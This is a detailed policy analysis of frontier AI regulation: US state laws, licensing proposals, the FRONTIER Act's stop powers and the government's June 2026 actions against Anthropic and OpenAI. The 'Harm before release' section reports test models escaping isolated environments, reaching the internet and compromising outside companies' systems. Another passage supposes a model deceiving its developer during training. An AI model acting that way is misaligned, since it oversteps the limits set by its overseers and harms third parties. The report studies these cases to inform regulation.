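Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It uses the same compute threshold, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* points out that Executive Order 14110 used it too. The duty to report a planned run ended with the federal scheme, but the threshold is still in use.

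The Illinois law takes effect in two stages. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists registration and whistleblower protection among the duties that start on 1 January 2027, with the framework and audits following a year later. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, companies register as they do in New York, except that they must renew every year. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The agency also receives summaries of internal-use assessments, normally every three months, and the law exempts these filings from public disclosure. Penalties match New York's, according to National Law Review.

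Illinois adds a yearly audit. A large developer must hire an independent auditor with expertise in frontier model safety, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the Act, and reports on whether the company has substantially complied with its obligations and how good its internal controls are. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

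The audit requirement partly answers the complaint that nobody checks compliance with SB 53. An auditor with full access can find out that a company skipped a risk assessment its framework calls for, whereas California's officials would have to wait for a tip. But the audit covers only the framework and the company's published reports, and the Act does not require auditors to measure how much compute a run used.

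### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also imposes duties based on training compute. A company whose system was trained with more compute than a threshold set by government decree must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life and submit the results to the science ministry. The law therefore covers developers of very large models, but they report on their risk management rather than give notice of planned training runs.

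Chinese rules from 2023 require providers of generative AI services to undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities if the services are offered to the public and could influence opinion or mobilise people. The rules also set standards for training data, but they exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public in China, so a company can do a training run without filing anything under them.

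### No state requires notice of a run

None of the three US state laws requires a developer to report a training run before it starts. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists six main obligations under SB 53, and none of them applies to the decision to train. The required framework only has to cover how a company reviews risks before deploying a model or using it extensively internally. A company could choose to add a review before training, and would then have to carry it out.

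California does not register developers either. New York and Illinois do, and their ban on developing a model without registering comes closest to a duty before training. Suppose a company registers in New York in January 2027 and in June begins a training run there of 10^27 operations, ten times the threshold. Its names, owners and contacts haven't changed, so it has nothing to update. The state might first learn of the new model from a summary of internal use or from the report on its release. If the company trained the model for eight months and then neither used nor released it, the state might never learn of it.

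The registration duty is also not a licence, although the words "no large frontier developer may develop" make it sound like one. Neither statute requires officials to judge whether the company is fit to train a model, or allows them to refuse a complete statement because they think the company is dangerous.

Officials could still receive information during a run in other ways. If something goes wrong, an employee could alert the attorney general, or a partly trained model could deceive its developer seriously enough to count as a critical safety incident. The quarterly summaries are a more regular source, but they concern internal use, and the statutes require a summary of "any assessment", so a company that has not yet assessed a model in training may have nothing to send.

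New York may be able to close the gap without a new law. The disclosure statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and the office may consider additional reporting requirements that serve safety and transparency. Officials could try to use these provisions to ask for the size and start date of planned runs. A developer might reply that the legislature listed the contents of the statement and did not include such details, and it is unclear who would win. In Illinois, the agency can also decide what information the statement must contain, but the Act has no comparable clause on additional reports.

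Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws a de facto national standard, because developers of frontier models will operate in all three states. If so, the standard lets a registered company begin a training run of any size without telling anyone. A federal law requiring notice of runs would therefore add a new duty rather than just replace existing state ones.

### What authorities have done with the filings

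SB 53 is the only one of the state laws that has produced a year of filings, and the public can see very little of what California has done with them. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, starting in January 2027. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. All three states will report incidents only as anonymous totals. SB 53 does not require the Office to publish anything about the internal-use summaries, the filings that come closest to describing models still in development.

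*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, is the fullest study of SB 53 so far. It describes the law as an attempt to escape a dilemma. If legislators act too early, they may entrench rules that do not work, but if they wait for evidence, the harm may come first. The law therefore lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence, which public bodies are then supposed to check.

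Ziosi and colleagues describe California's checks as unfinished. They leave open how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incoming incident reports. They say the state also needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. A state that has not settled these basic parts of a reporting system is probably not learning much from its filings. Ziosi and colleagues still regard the law as a critical first step whose results could guide federal policy. Several contributors have ties to the subject. One has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another, Cuéllar, who had also co-written the proposal for a national registry, has joined Anthropic.

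California's first year offers little evidence so far that a register will prepare officials for licensing. It is not a fair test, though, because the state collects no notices of planned runs and its emergency office had not examined AI developers before.

### The rules compared

| | Commerce proposal (2024) | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
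| Status | Never final | Duty since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Trigger | Run above 10^26 operations, or cluster above 10^20 per second | Model above 10^25 FLOP | Model above 10^26; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | As in California | As in California |
| Notice of a planned run | Yes | Yes, once the developer knows it will pass the threshold | No | No, but the company must register | No, but the company must register |
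| Deadline | Quarterly, looking six months ahead | Two weeks | At release; every three months for internal use; 15 days for incidents | As in California, but 72 hours for incidents | As in New York |
| Contents | Planned runs and clusters, then answers to questions | Proof that the model meets the threshold | Framework, release report, internal-use summaries, incidents | The same, plus company details | The same as New York, plus a yearly audit |
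| Recipient | Bureau of Industry and Security | European Commission | Office of Emergency Services; the public | Office in the Department of Financial Services; the public | Emergency management agency, attorney general; the public |
| Confidentiality | Under the Defense Production Act | Trade secrets protected; list of models public | Incident and internal-use filings exempt from disclosure | As in California; list of companies public | As in New York |
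| Follow-up powers | Questions and corrections | Documents, evaluations, removal from the market | Review of incident reports | Review of incident reports; further reporting rules | Review of incident reports; access to audit reports |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000 or a year in prison | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for not registering | As in New York |

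## The case for requiring a licence to train

No AI law in Europe or the United States lets an official block a training run before it starts. Supporters of licensing want officials to have that power because some of the possible harms are too large for anyone to compensate and could happen before a model is released. They also think the developer should have to show that a run is acceptably safe. They add that caution puts a company at less of a disadvantage when the law requires it of competitors too.

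### Harm that nobody could repay

A company that may have to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to be careful, but only up to the value of what it owns. An opinion essay in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, traces the problem to limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. The essay calls this a privilege that makes sense only if someone insures, regulates or compensates the harm a company does to others. After an explosion at a chemical plant, victims can draw on insurance, bonds and compensation funds. No fund could pay for a catastrophe as large as those some AI companies describe, so the essay concludes that regulation has to come first.

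Suppose a developer has $100 billion in assets, and its next training run has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. A $2 billion security measure would halve that chance, preventing 0.005 × $1 trillion = $5 billion of expected harm, so its benefit to society would exceed its cost. But a court can take at most $100 billion from the developer, so the measure would save the developer only 0.005 × $100 billion = $500 million in expected losses. A developer that considers only its own losses will not pay for it.

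Higher damages would not help, because the company has nothing more to lose. Compulsory insurance would help up to the limit of what insurers can pay. The state could also require the measure by law without a licence, by setting a security standard and sending inspectors. Under a licence, unlike an ordinary standard, the company must pass a check before it can start. This matters most when a breach could lead to irreversible harm before an inspector finds it.

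### Harm before release

A licence to train could require developers to meet a given level of security against theft from the first day of the run. RAND has defined five such levels for AI developers. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third, at which it could probably keep out criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Protection against a hostile state would require the fourth or fifth.

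A model can also do damage during testing. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) lists several cases from this year. OpenAI disclosed in July that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Claude models reached the real systems of three organisations from outside evaluators' test environments, and a Meta model hacked another company after a misconfigured test gave it internet access.

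None of this harm came through a product on sale, so a rule that applied only at release would have missed it. A training licence may not have prevented it either. A regulator might have required better isolation as a condition of approval, but a company can still set up a test wrongly after an official approves the plan. The incidents support binding safety conditions throughout development, and requiring approval is one way to impose them.

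### The burden of proof and the pressure to hurry

Officials with only a stop power must find evidence that a run is dangerous, and the developer holds most of that evidence. Under a licence, the developer must supply evidence that the run is acceptably safe. The two rules give different results only when the evidence is inconclusive, in which case the run goes ahead under a stop power but not under a licence. Anyone who thinks the evidence will usually be inconclusive and a mistake could be irreversible has a strong reason to prefer a licence. Someone who expects most of these runs to be harmless will think a licence blocks useful models without improving safety.

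Requiring developers to produce convincing evidence before they can proceed also gives them a reason to pay for better tests. If they could proceed anyway, they might prefer not to know what those tests would show.

Competition also discourages caution. Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to spend three months on security before a run. If both wait, each earns $6 billion. If neither waits, each earns $5 billion, because accidents drive away some customers. If only one waits, it earns $1 billion and its rival earns $8 billion. Each company earns more by going ahead, whatever the other does, so neither waits and each earns $5 billion. A law that made both wait would raise that to $6 billion each. A notification rule would not change their choices, because neither company loses anything by reporting that it will not wait.

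Long-term computing contracts may add to the pressure. A Common Dreams essay cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade, about 80 percent of which it cannot cancel. If the payments are spread evenly, the company would owe about $41 billion a year even during a pause. The essay therefore calls for officials to have the power to pause training regardless of such contracts. However, its proposed licence would apply to companies selling shares to the public and those already listed on a stock exchange, so a developer that stayed private could apparently avoid it.

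The example with two developers assumes the law covers both. A rival in a country without the rule could still go ahead and earn the $8 billion.

### A licensing procedure, step by step

*Certified Safe*, Salvador's 2024 report, proposes a specific approval procedure, modelled on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new types of aircraft. A federal regulator would oversee any model that a company plans to train with more than some large amount of compute.

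1. **Training authorisation.** Before the run, the company submits details of the model, a timetable and an estimate of how the model's capabilities will develop during training. It must also show that it has the agreed safety and security measures in place. The run is unlawful until the regulator authorises it.
2. **Monitored training.** During the run, the regulator lists the requirements that the model must meet before deployment, and the company plans experiments to test each one. Salvador calls the list a certification basis. It might say, for example, that the model must not substantially help an amateur to make a nerve agent. The company could then propose to compare the plans that volunteers write with and without the model's help.
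3. **Proof of compliance.** Once training ends, the company carries out the experiments, and the regulator checks the results against the list.
4. **Deployment card.** If the model passes, the regulator issues a document that states the conditions for lawful deployment and the safety and security measures that must continue afterwards.

The company therefore needs approval twice. The first decision rests largely on its plans and security, and the second on tests of the finished model. This reduces the need to predict what the model will be able to do, although the first application still includes a forecast. Salvador also recommends estimating capabilities from copies of the model saved during training, which would show how far off the forecast was.

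The developer takes a financial risk because it pays for the run before it knows whether it may sell the result, and starts before the regulator has finished the list of requirements. It might respond by building safety into the model early, or it might use the model internally and never apply for permission to deploy it. Salvador names unsanctioned internal use as one of the main difficulties of his scheme.

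He bases his confidence in the FAA model on its results. When he wrote, only two people had died in American commercial aviation since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. That record also reflects pilot training, air traffic control and decades of accident investigation, so it cannot show how much certification contributed. It also leaves out the 346 people killed in the 2018 and 2019 crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified.

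Salvador thinks that running his scheme well depends on better methods of testing models, agreement on what makes a model ready for deployment, and better ways to detect large uses of compute. He calls work on all three urgent, because approval will not be effective without it.

### Lower thresholds and later approvals

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the British campaign group ControlAI, proposes a broader system. It would turn the UK's AI Security Institute, which now only advises the government, into a regulator that issues three kinds of licence. A developer would need a training licence for a run above 10^25 FLOP, and would have to submit a risk-reduction plan that includes procedures for shutting down an unacceptably dangerous system. Cloud companies and data centres with more than 10^17 FLOP/s would need a compute licence, which would require them to track their hardware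 and check who their customers are. A third licence would cover applications built on a licensed model, with automatic approval for those that do not make the model significantly more capable.

The two numerical thresholds do not match closely. About 320 A100 chips reach 10^17 FLOP/s at their rated speed, and a data centre of that size would need more than three years to perform 10^25 operations. The low capacity threshold would help officials find a developer that split a run across many small sites, but it would also cover many businesses that could never complete a licensed run alone. The US Department of Commerce's 2024 proposal set its cluster threshold a thousand times higher.

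ControlAI would also forbid some capabilities outright, even in models below the threshold. It would ban systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks, and it would bar AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems. The second rule would affect current practice, because companies already use models to help build their successors. The regulator's board would set the thresholds and could order a model shut down.

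Belfield would introduce approval more gradually, by strengthening duties that companies already had in 2024. A risk assessment before a run would include evidence of the expected capabilities, details of information security and a testing plan. Independent assessors could comment on it before the state took on the power to approve or refuse. At release, a dissatisfied regulator could ask for more tests, better safeguards or further training instead of rejecting the model.

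One proposal would enforce licensing through access to chips. A government could allow only companies that accept oversight to accumulate the most advanced chips, so a developer that refused would lack the equipment for a frontier run. This could be more effective than a fine, but it would also give the official who controls the chip supply great power over a company, including over matters unrelated to safety.

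### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most restrictive of these proposals is now before Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September (H.R. 10538 in the House). It would permanently ban one class of system, temporarily pause other advanced development, and introduce a licensing system after the pause.

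Sanders and Casar changed their description of the banned systems between the two dates. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Their later statement, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains. The earlier wording might have covered models already in use. Both versions also include systems capable of disempowering humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

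The pause on other advanced models would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules and a procedure for reviewing models. Companies would then need authorisation to develop or distribute a qualifying model, and approval before deploying each one, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). The department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled.

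The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison* reports that the sponsors would let the secretary's office alone set and update the criteria for "advanced AI". A threshold that officials can change will not go out of date as quickly as a number in a statute. But a secretary could also exempt nearly every company by raising the threshold, or extend the licence requirement to much smaller developers by lowering it.

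The penalties are far heavier than those in the state laws. Tom's Guide describes fines and up to 20 years in prison for certain company decision-makers and outside individuals who recklessly break the law. The News International adds that employees could face a ten-year ban from the industry. A company could lose its authorisation, forfeit assets and intellectual property, or suffer what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk explains as forced, permanent dissolution. A rich company cannot treat prison sentences as a business expense. The recklessness standard also gives some protection to a developer who reasonably expected a model to fall outside the banned class but turned out to be wrong.

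Several employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind who said he was not speaking for his employer. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said it was unlikely to pass in the Republican Congress. The November elections improved its prospects, and Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona has called for a pause and a ban on the new majority's first day. But the bill is still in committee and will lapse when this Congress ends in January, so the sponsors would have to introduce it again. They would also need support from moderate Democrats and either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

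| | *Certified Safe* | ControlAI | Belfield | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that need approval | Above a large compute threshold | Above 10^25 FLOP | Particular frontier runs, at a later stage | Advanced models, as the new department defines them |
| Approval after training | Before deployment | For applications built on the model | Before release of high-risk models, at a later stage | Before deployment |
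| Control of computing | More research on tracking it | Licence above 10^17 FLOP/s | Chips only for companies that comply | Export controls |
| Other main powers | Conditions on deployment | Banned capabilities, shutdown orders | Halting runs that break the rules | Pause, permanent ban, shutdown orders, prison |

### What makes drug approval work

Advocates of licensing often point to medicines, and the history of US drug law partly supports them. In 1937 a company sold a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide after checking only its flavour, appearance and smell. The liquid contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. As *Certified Safe* recounts, Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. A company could then sell the drug unless the FDA objected within 60 days, so the law created a waiting period rather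 than a full licence. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mainly abroad, Congress extended the period to 180 days, required proof that a drug works, and ended the rule that a drug could go on sale if the FDA failed to object.

Thalidomide caused 17 abnormal births in the United States even though the FDA had not yet approved it, because its distributor had given it to doctors for trial use. Controls on sale alone left patients exposed during testing. The law now requires a separate check before the first trial on people. A company files an application and may begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects. Even the best-known licensing system uses a waiting period for early experiments and requires explicit approval only for sale.

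Prior approval suits medicines because a drug is a fixed substance, sold at a stated dose for a stated illness. Patients in a trial resemble the patients who will take the drug later, so the results carry over. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none dies of it, statisticians can be about 95 percent confident that it kills fewer than one patient in 1,000. (In general, if something is tried n times without a failure, they can be equally confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n.) A trial also limits the damage, since a dangerous drug harms mainly the participants, and doctors can stop giving it.

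A general-purpose model has no fixed use, and some users will deliberately look for ways around its safeguards, so testing a random sample of ordinary requests shows little about what those users will find. Even with representative attempts, an examiner would need about three million without a failure to show that a model gives catastrophic help in fewer than one in a million. Nobody can retrieve every copy of a published model either, whereas in 1937 FDA staff tracked down the remaining 234 gallons of a poisonous medicine.

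Some features of AI make licensing easier. Only a few companies can afford frontier runs, and they develop models in similar enough stages that officials can attach checks to those stages. The missing conditions make it hard to certify that a finished model is safe for every use, but they matter less for a training licence based on how well a company secures its weights and isolates its test systems.

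### The dispute over established companies

Critics have long suspected that large developers support licensing because it would keep competitors out. *Certified Safe* names Sam Altman and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, among the public supporters of approval regulation. Newcomers are less able to pay for an application and wait for an answer, and established companies' experts are likely to help write the standards.

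Belfield's answer rests on cost. He expects large training runs to become too expensive for any university, open-source group or start-up to attempt, so a licence would fall on the largest companies and their partners. On this view, the cost of computing keeps newcomers out, not the law. The argument works if the licensing threshold rises with the frontier, but less well if the threshold is fixed, because chips become cheaper and better methods get more from each operation, and more companies would need a licence each year. It also does not apply to the small data centres that would need ControlAI's compute licence.

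A licence could also concentrate power by restricting the publication of weights. A regulator cannot recall a published model, so it has good reason to refuse permission to publish one. Universities and small businesses would then have to rent the best models from a few companies, which could set prices and decide who gets access. They would also be unable to examine those models independently. Supporters of licensing can reply that the state could require access for researchers and enforce competition law against the large developers. Those measures would reduce the harm to competition, but outsiders would still lack the freedom that comes with owning a copy.

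A general pause would directly hurt the leading companies, which makes it an unlikely tool for protecting them, and the sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act present it as a restraint on "Big Tech". But it would also preserve their lead while it lasted, since nobody could lawfully train a model to overtake them. The effect on competition therefore depends more on the threshold, the length of the wait and the treatment of models already on sale than on who supports the law.

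### Officials, politics and foreign rivals

A licensing agency needs people who understand frontier models, and AI companies pay such people far more than governments do. But the number of applications may be manageable. If five to ten companies each attempt one or two frontier runs a year, as Belfield expected, the agency would receive 5 to 20 applications. If each takes ten specialists three months to review, even 20 applications would require only 50 full-time reviewers, plus inspectors and support staff. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover many more runs, and checking applications and data centres would take a much larger organisation.

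Setting up a new agency is harder than running an established one. ControlAI proposes building on an institute that already has technical staff. The Sanders–Casar bill would instead stop advanced development until a new department was ready, so any delay in hiring would prolong the pause. An administration that disliked the industry could extend the pause by leaving posts empty, and one that favoured the industry could approve weak rules quickly.

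This is part of a wider worry about discretion. An official who can refuse a run can demand something in return for approval, and a company may lose billions if a single run is refused. Common Dreams supports licensing but warns that no administration should use it to extract favours, such as unrestricted military access to models. Published criteria, written reasons, appeals to a court and Salvador's itemised list of requirements would all make such bargains harder. But an agency tied to a fixed list may have to approve a model with a danger that nobody thought to include.

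The remaining objection concerns other countries. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a Washington think tank, attacked the Sanders–Casar plan the day it was announced, arguing that a ban would sacrifice medical and scientific advances, higher productivity and lower costs for families. This argument is strongest against the permanent ban, because a licensing regime would prevent only the benefits of the runs it refuses and delay the rest. But each delay could still give a foreign competitor time to catch up.

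Companies could not easily move abroad, because a frontier run needs a huge data centre, a lot of electricity and scarce chips. To prevent such moves, Belfield would deny advanced chips to countries without an approved system of regulation. A Common Dreams essay compares the problem to nuclear proliferation, which rival states limited through a treaty and international inspections, and notes that a few factories make the most advanced chips. These proposals need cooperation that does not yet exist. According to the essay, President Trump rejected working with China on AI after meeting President Xi in September, and agreed only to a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

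The strength of the objection also depends on which country acts. Britain alone could do little about models trained elsewhere, even if it required a licence for every large run at home. The United States has more influence, since many of the leading developers are American and it can restrict exports of advanced chips. But a US licence would leave Chinese developers free to continue with the chips they have. Whether that makes the world more dangerous depends on how far behind they are, and on whether the runs that the United States delays would have done serious harm.

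## Notice combined with a power to delay or stop a run

With a power to delay or stop training runs, the state lets most of them go ahead on the developer's timetable and steps in only when one looks dangerous. How well this works depends on what triggers the power, who has to prove what, how long the state may take, and who reviews the decision.

Officials could rarely act on a model still in training if the law set a narrow condition for stepping in, such as a likely disaster within days, but a vague condition such as "unacceptable risk" would let them stop almost any run. If officials have to prove the danger, they also need the right to demand the developer's documents.

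A waiting period causes little delay if the developer files early. Suppose a company settles its plan on 1 March and its chips become available on 1 May. A 30-day wait starting on 1 March would not delay the run, but a 90-day wait would delay it by 29 days. An order to stop a run in progress leaves expensive chips idle. But the developer can later resume from the latest saved copy of the model, so a mistaken order need not waste the whole run.

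A court can review an order to stop or delay a run either before or after the order takes effect. If a judge must approve the order first, the company can continue the run while the judge decides, even if the danger is real. If the review comes afterward, a mistaken order harms the company until the judge overturns it.

### Mergers and new chemicals

US merger law has combined notice with a waiting period since the 1970s. Under the Hart–Scott–Rodino Act, companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice, and normally wait 30 days. If the agencies do nothing, the companies may then merge. If a deal worries the agencies, they can demand more documents (a "second request"), and the companies must usually wait another 30 days after supplying them. The agencies still need a court order to block the merger.

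According to the two agencies' annual report for fiscal year 2023, companies reported 1,805 transactions and the agencies issued 37 second requests, about 2 percent of the total. The agencies took enforcement action against 28 mergers, including some that the companies then abandoned or changed. These figures exclude deals that companies never proposed because their lawyers expected the agencies to challenge them.

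The Toxic Substances Control Act requires a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it manufactures a new chemical. Until 2016, the company could start production if the EPA had not acted within those 90 days. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that the EPA had reviewed about 32,000 new chemicals since 1979 and had acted to reduce the risks of more than 3,500 of them. Only about 15 percent of notices included health or safety test data, so the EPA mostly predicted a chemical's effects from those of similar molecules.

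Congress changed the rule in 2016. The EPA must now reach a finding on each new chemical before production starts, so the system is in effect a licensing regime. In 2023 the GAO found that the agency had completed less than a tenth of its reviews within 90 days over the previous six years. The new rule delays harmless chemicals as well as dangerous ones, but under the old rule some chemicals went into production without a proper assessment.

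An AI regulator would have far fewer cases than merger or chemical regulators do. If companies filed 20 notices a year and each began a 60-day wait, officials would have three or four open at a time and could study each one closely. But they would have less evidence to study, because a model does not exist before its training run, whereas merging companies already have prices and market shares, and a new chemical usually exists in a laboratory. Merger officials can also rely on decades of court rulings about what harms competition.

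Mistakes are also harder to correct than in merger review, because a court can break up a company after a bad merger, but nobody can recover every copy of stolen weights. A waiting period before training would give officials time to check the developer's plans and security, but they would also need the power to stop a run after it began.

### The interventions of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced a company to withdraw frontier models for the first time, and it had no procedure designed for doing so. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with safeguards against use in cyberattacks. In *The week that changed AI*, Nolan (2026) traces the government's action to researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, who found a way around the safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic about the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it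 to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else, and they sent him to the Treasury secretary.

The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the models, and the Department of Commerce gave it 90 minutes. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the government had not previously indicated it considered the model a security threat. Commerce then imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the software. Commerce's rules can treat giving a foreign national access to technology as an export, even inside the United States.

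Anthropic had no way to restrict Fable 5 to US citizens, so it disabled the affected models worldwide (HSF Kramer, *License to model*, 2026). On 26 June the government let the company give Mythos 5 to a limited group of vetted users, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. HSF Kramer, a law firm, considers the episode the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. Anthropic cooperated instead of suing, so no court decided whether the department had used its power lawfully.

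President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the June order that Koonin describes, ten days before the export controls. Its voluntary framework would give the government access to a frontier model for 30 days before release, according to Spencer Fane's *When the models move faster than the rules*. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, calls the export controls a stark contradiction of the order's sentence against compulsory licensing, and argues that the administration's actions together amount to a licensing regime. The legal conflict is less clear, because the sentence stops officials from using the framework as authority for licensing but does not take away their powers under export law.

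The administration's request to OpenAI later that month was less forceful. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sam Altman told staff on 24 June that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of trusted partners. Officials would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. The request came out of talks with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy. It was not a legal order, but OpenAI had good reason to agree because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

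The government acted on the Anthropic flaw within about a day of Jassy's call, and a slower procedure might have left a dangerous tool available for weeks. But nobody had settled in advance which flaws would justify such an order, what evidence officials needed, or what repair would end it. The legal tool the government chose also turned a restriction on foreigners into a worldwide shutdown. Anthropic was already in conflict with the administration, which had banned it from the Pentagon in February (The Straits Times, *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*). Without published criteria, outsiders could not easily tell whether that conflict had influenced the decision.

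Both cases concerned access to models that already existed, so neither shows that the government could stop a training run. Export controls would be a poor tool for that. They might prevent a developer's foreign engineers from working on a run, but they do not obviously apply to a domestic run staffed only by US citizens.

### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) contains the most detailed stop power in any current US proposal. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the science committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

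Section 8 of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Its definition of catastrophic risk closely resembles California's, with the same thresholds of 50 people killed or seriously injured and $1 billion of damage.

The bill defines "imminent" as "present or impending". Under a literal reading, the risk must exist now but the disaster need not be close, so the secretary might be able to halt a run because thieves could steal the finished model. A court might instead give "imminent" its ordinary meaning and require a nearer danger. The developer could also argue that the bill covers only models that someone has made available or used, which would exclude an unfinished one. The bill's reference to "development" weakens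 that argument, and Congress could settle the matter by mentioning training runs in the text.

An order would come in two stages. Suppose the secretary issues a provisional order on 1 March, based on preliminary evidence. Normally the secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this step if the danger is too close. The developer has until 11 March to request a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the secretary must decide by 10 April and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The provisional order expires by 15 April at the latest, 45 days after it was issued.

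To keep the model suspended, the secretary must issue a final order before then, with a written finding and reasons. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal requires a new finding. The developer can apply to have the order removed and must get an answer within 14 days.

The state bears the burden of proof, but it also judges whether it has met that burden, because the secretary or a hearing officer the secretary appoints conducts the hearing. Except on constitutional claims, no court can review a provisional order until a final one follows. A federal court in Washington, DC, can then overturn the final order if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Under that standard, the court checks whether the secretary reasoned properly and cannot overturn the order merely because it would have decided differently.

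Anyone who breaks an order could face a civil penalty of $10 million a day. Seven days of penalties would equal Heim and Koessler's estimate of the computing cost of a 10^26 FLOP run. Wilful violations could also lead to up to ten years in prison. An order would normally cover later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, so a developer could not avoid it by training a close copy.

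The bill's main weakness as a system for notice and stopping is that large developers would have to register with the department but not report planned runs. The secretary would have to learn about a dangerous run in some other way. Developers would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, including any theft of weights, even if nobody had been injured. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed outside verifier, who would have to alert the secretary within 72 hours of concluding that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A newer company could train a model above the threshold without a verifier.

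The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that officials would see far more than they could act on. A developer must report any loss of control over a model, even one that harms nobody, but the secretary can issue an order only against a risk of mass casualties or damage above $1 billion. A loss of control can itself be evidence that a larger disaster is foreseeable, which narrows the gap. Officials still could not use this power against a developer with repeated small failures unless they could connect those failures to a catastrophe.

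The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This responds to what happened in June, but an administration could still restrict a model by citing a different reason, such as a foreign user's access to sensitive technology. In exchange for federal oversight, the bill would bar states from imposing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets.

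### A judge's order, a duty of care and an off switch

Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 uses nearly the same casualty and damage figures but gives the decision to a judge. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, outside evaluators must report an imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours. Commerce then has to apply to the federal court in Washington, DC, and no other agency may intervene.

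This would protect a company against an order like the one in June, which set a 90-minute deadline. It would also slow the response to a real emergency, although judges can issue temporary orders within hours when shown an urgent danger. The evaluators' 72 hours plus even a quick hearing could leave a dangerous model running for several days. Accounts of the draft describe a power over a model's release or use, not over its training. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times.

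Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill, according to a Reuters report summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. If a block took effect at once, a company would have to sue to release its model, whereas under Anthropic's draft the government would have to go to court to stop a release. By mid-September, the negotiators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have.

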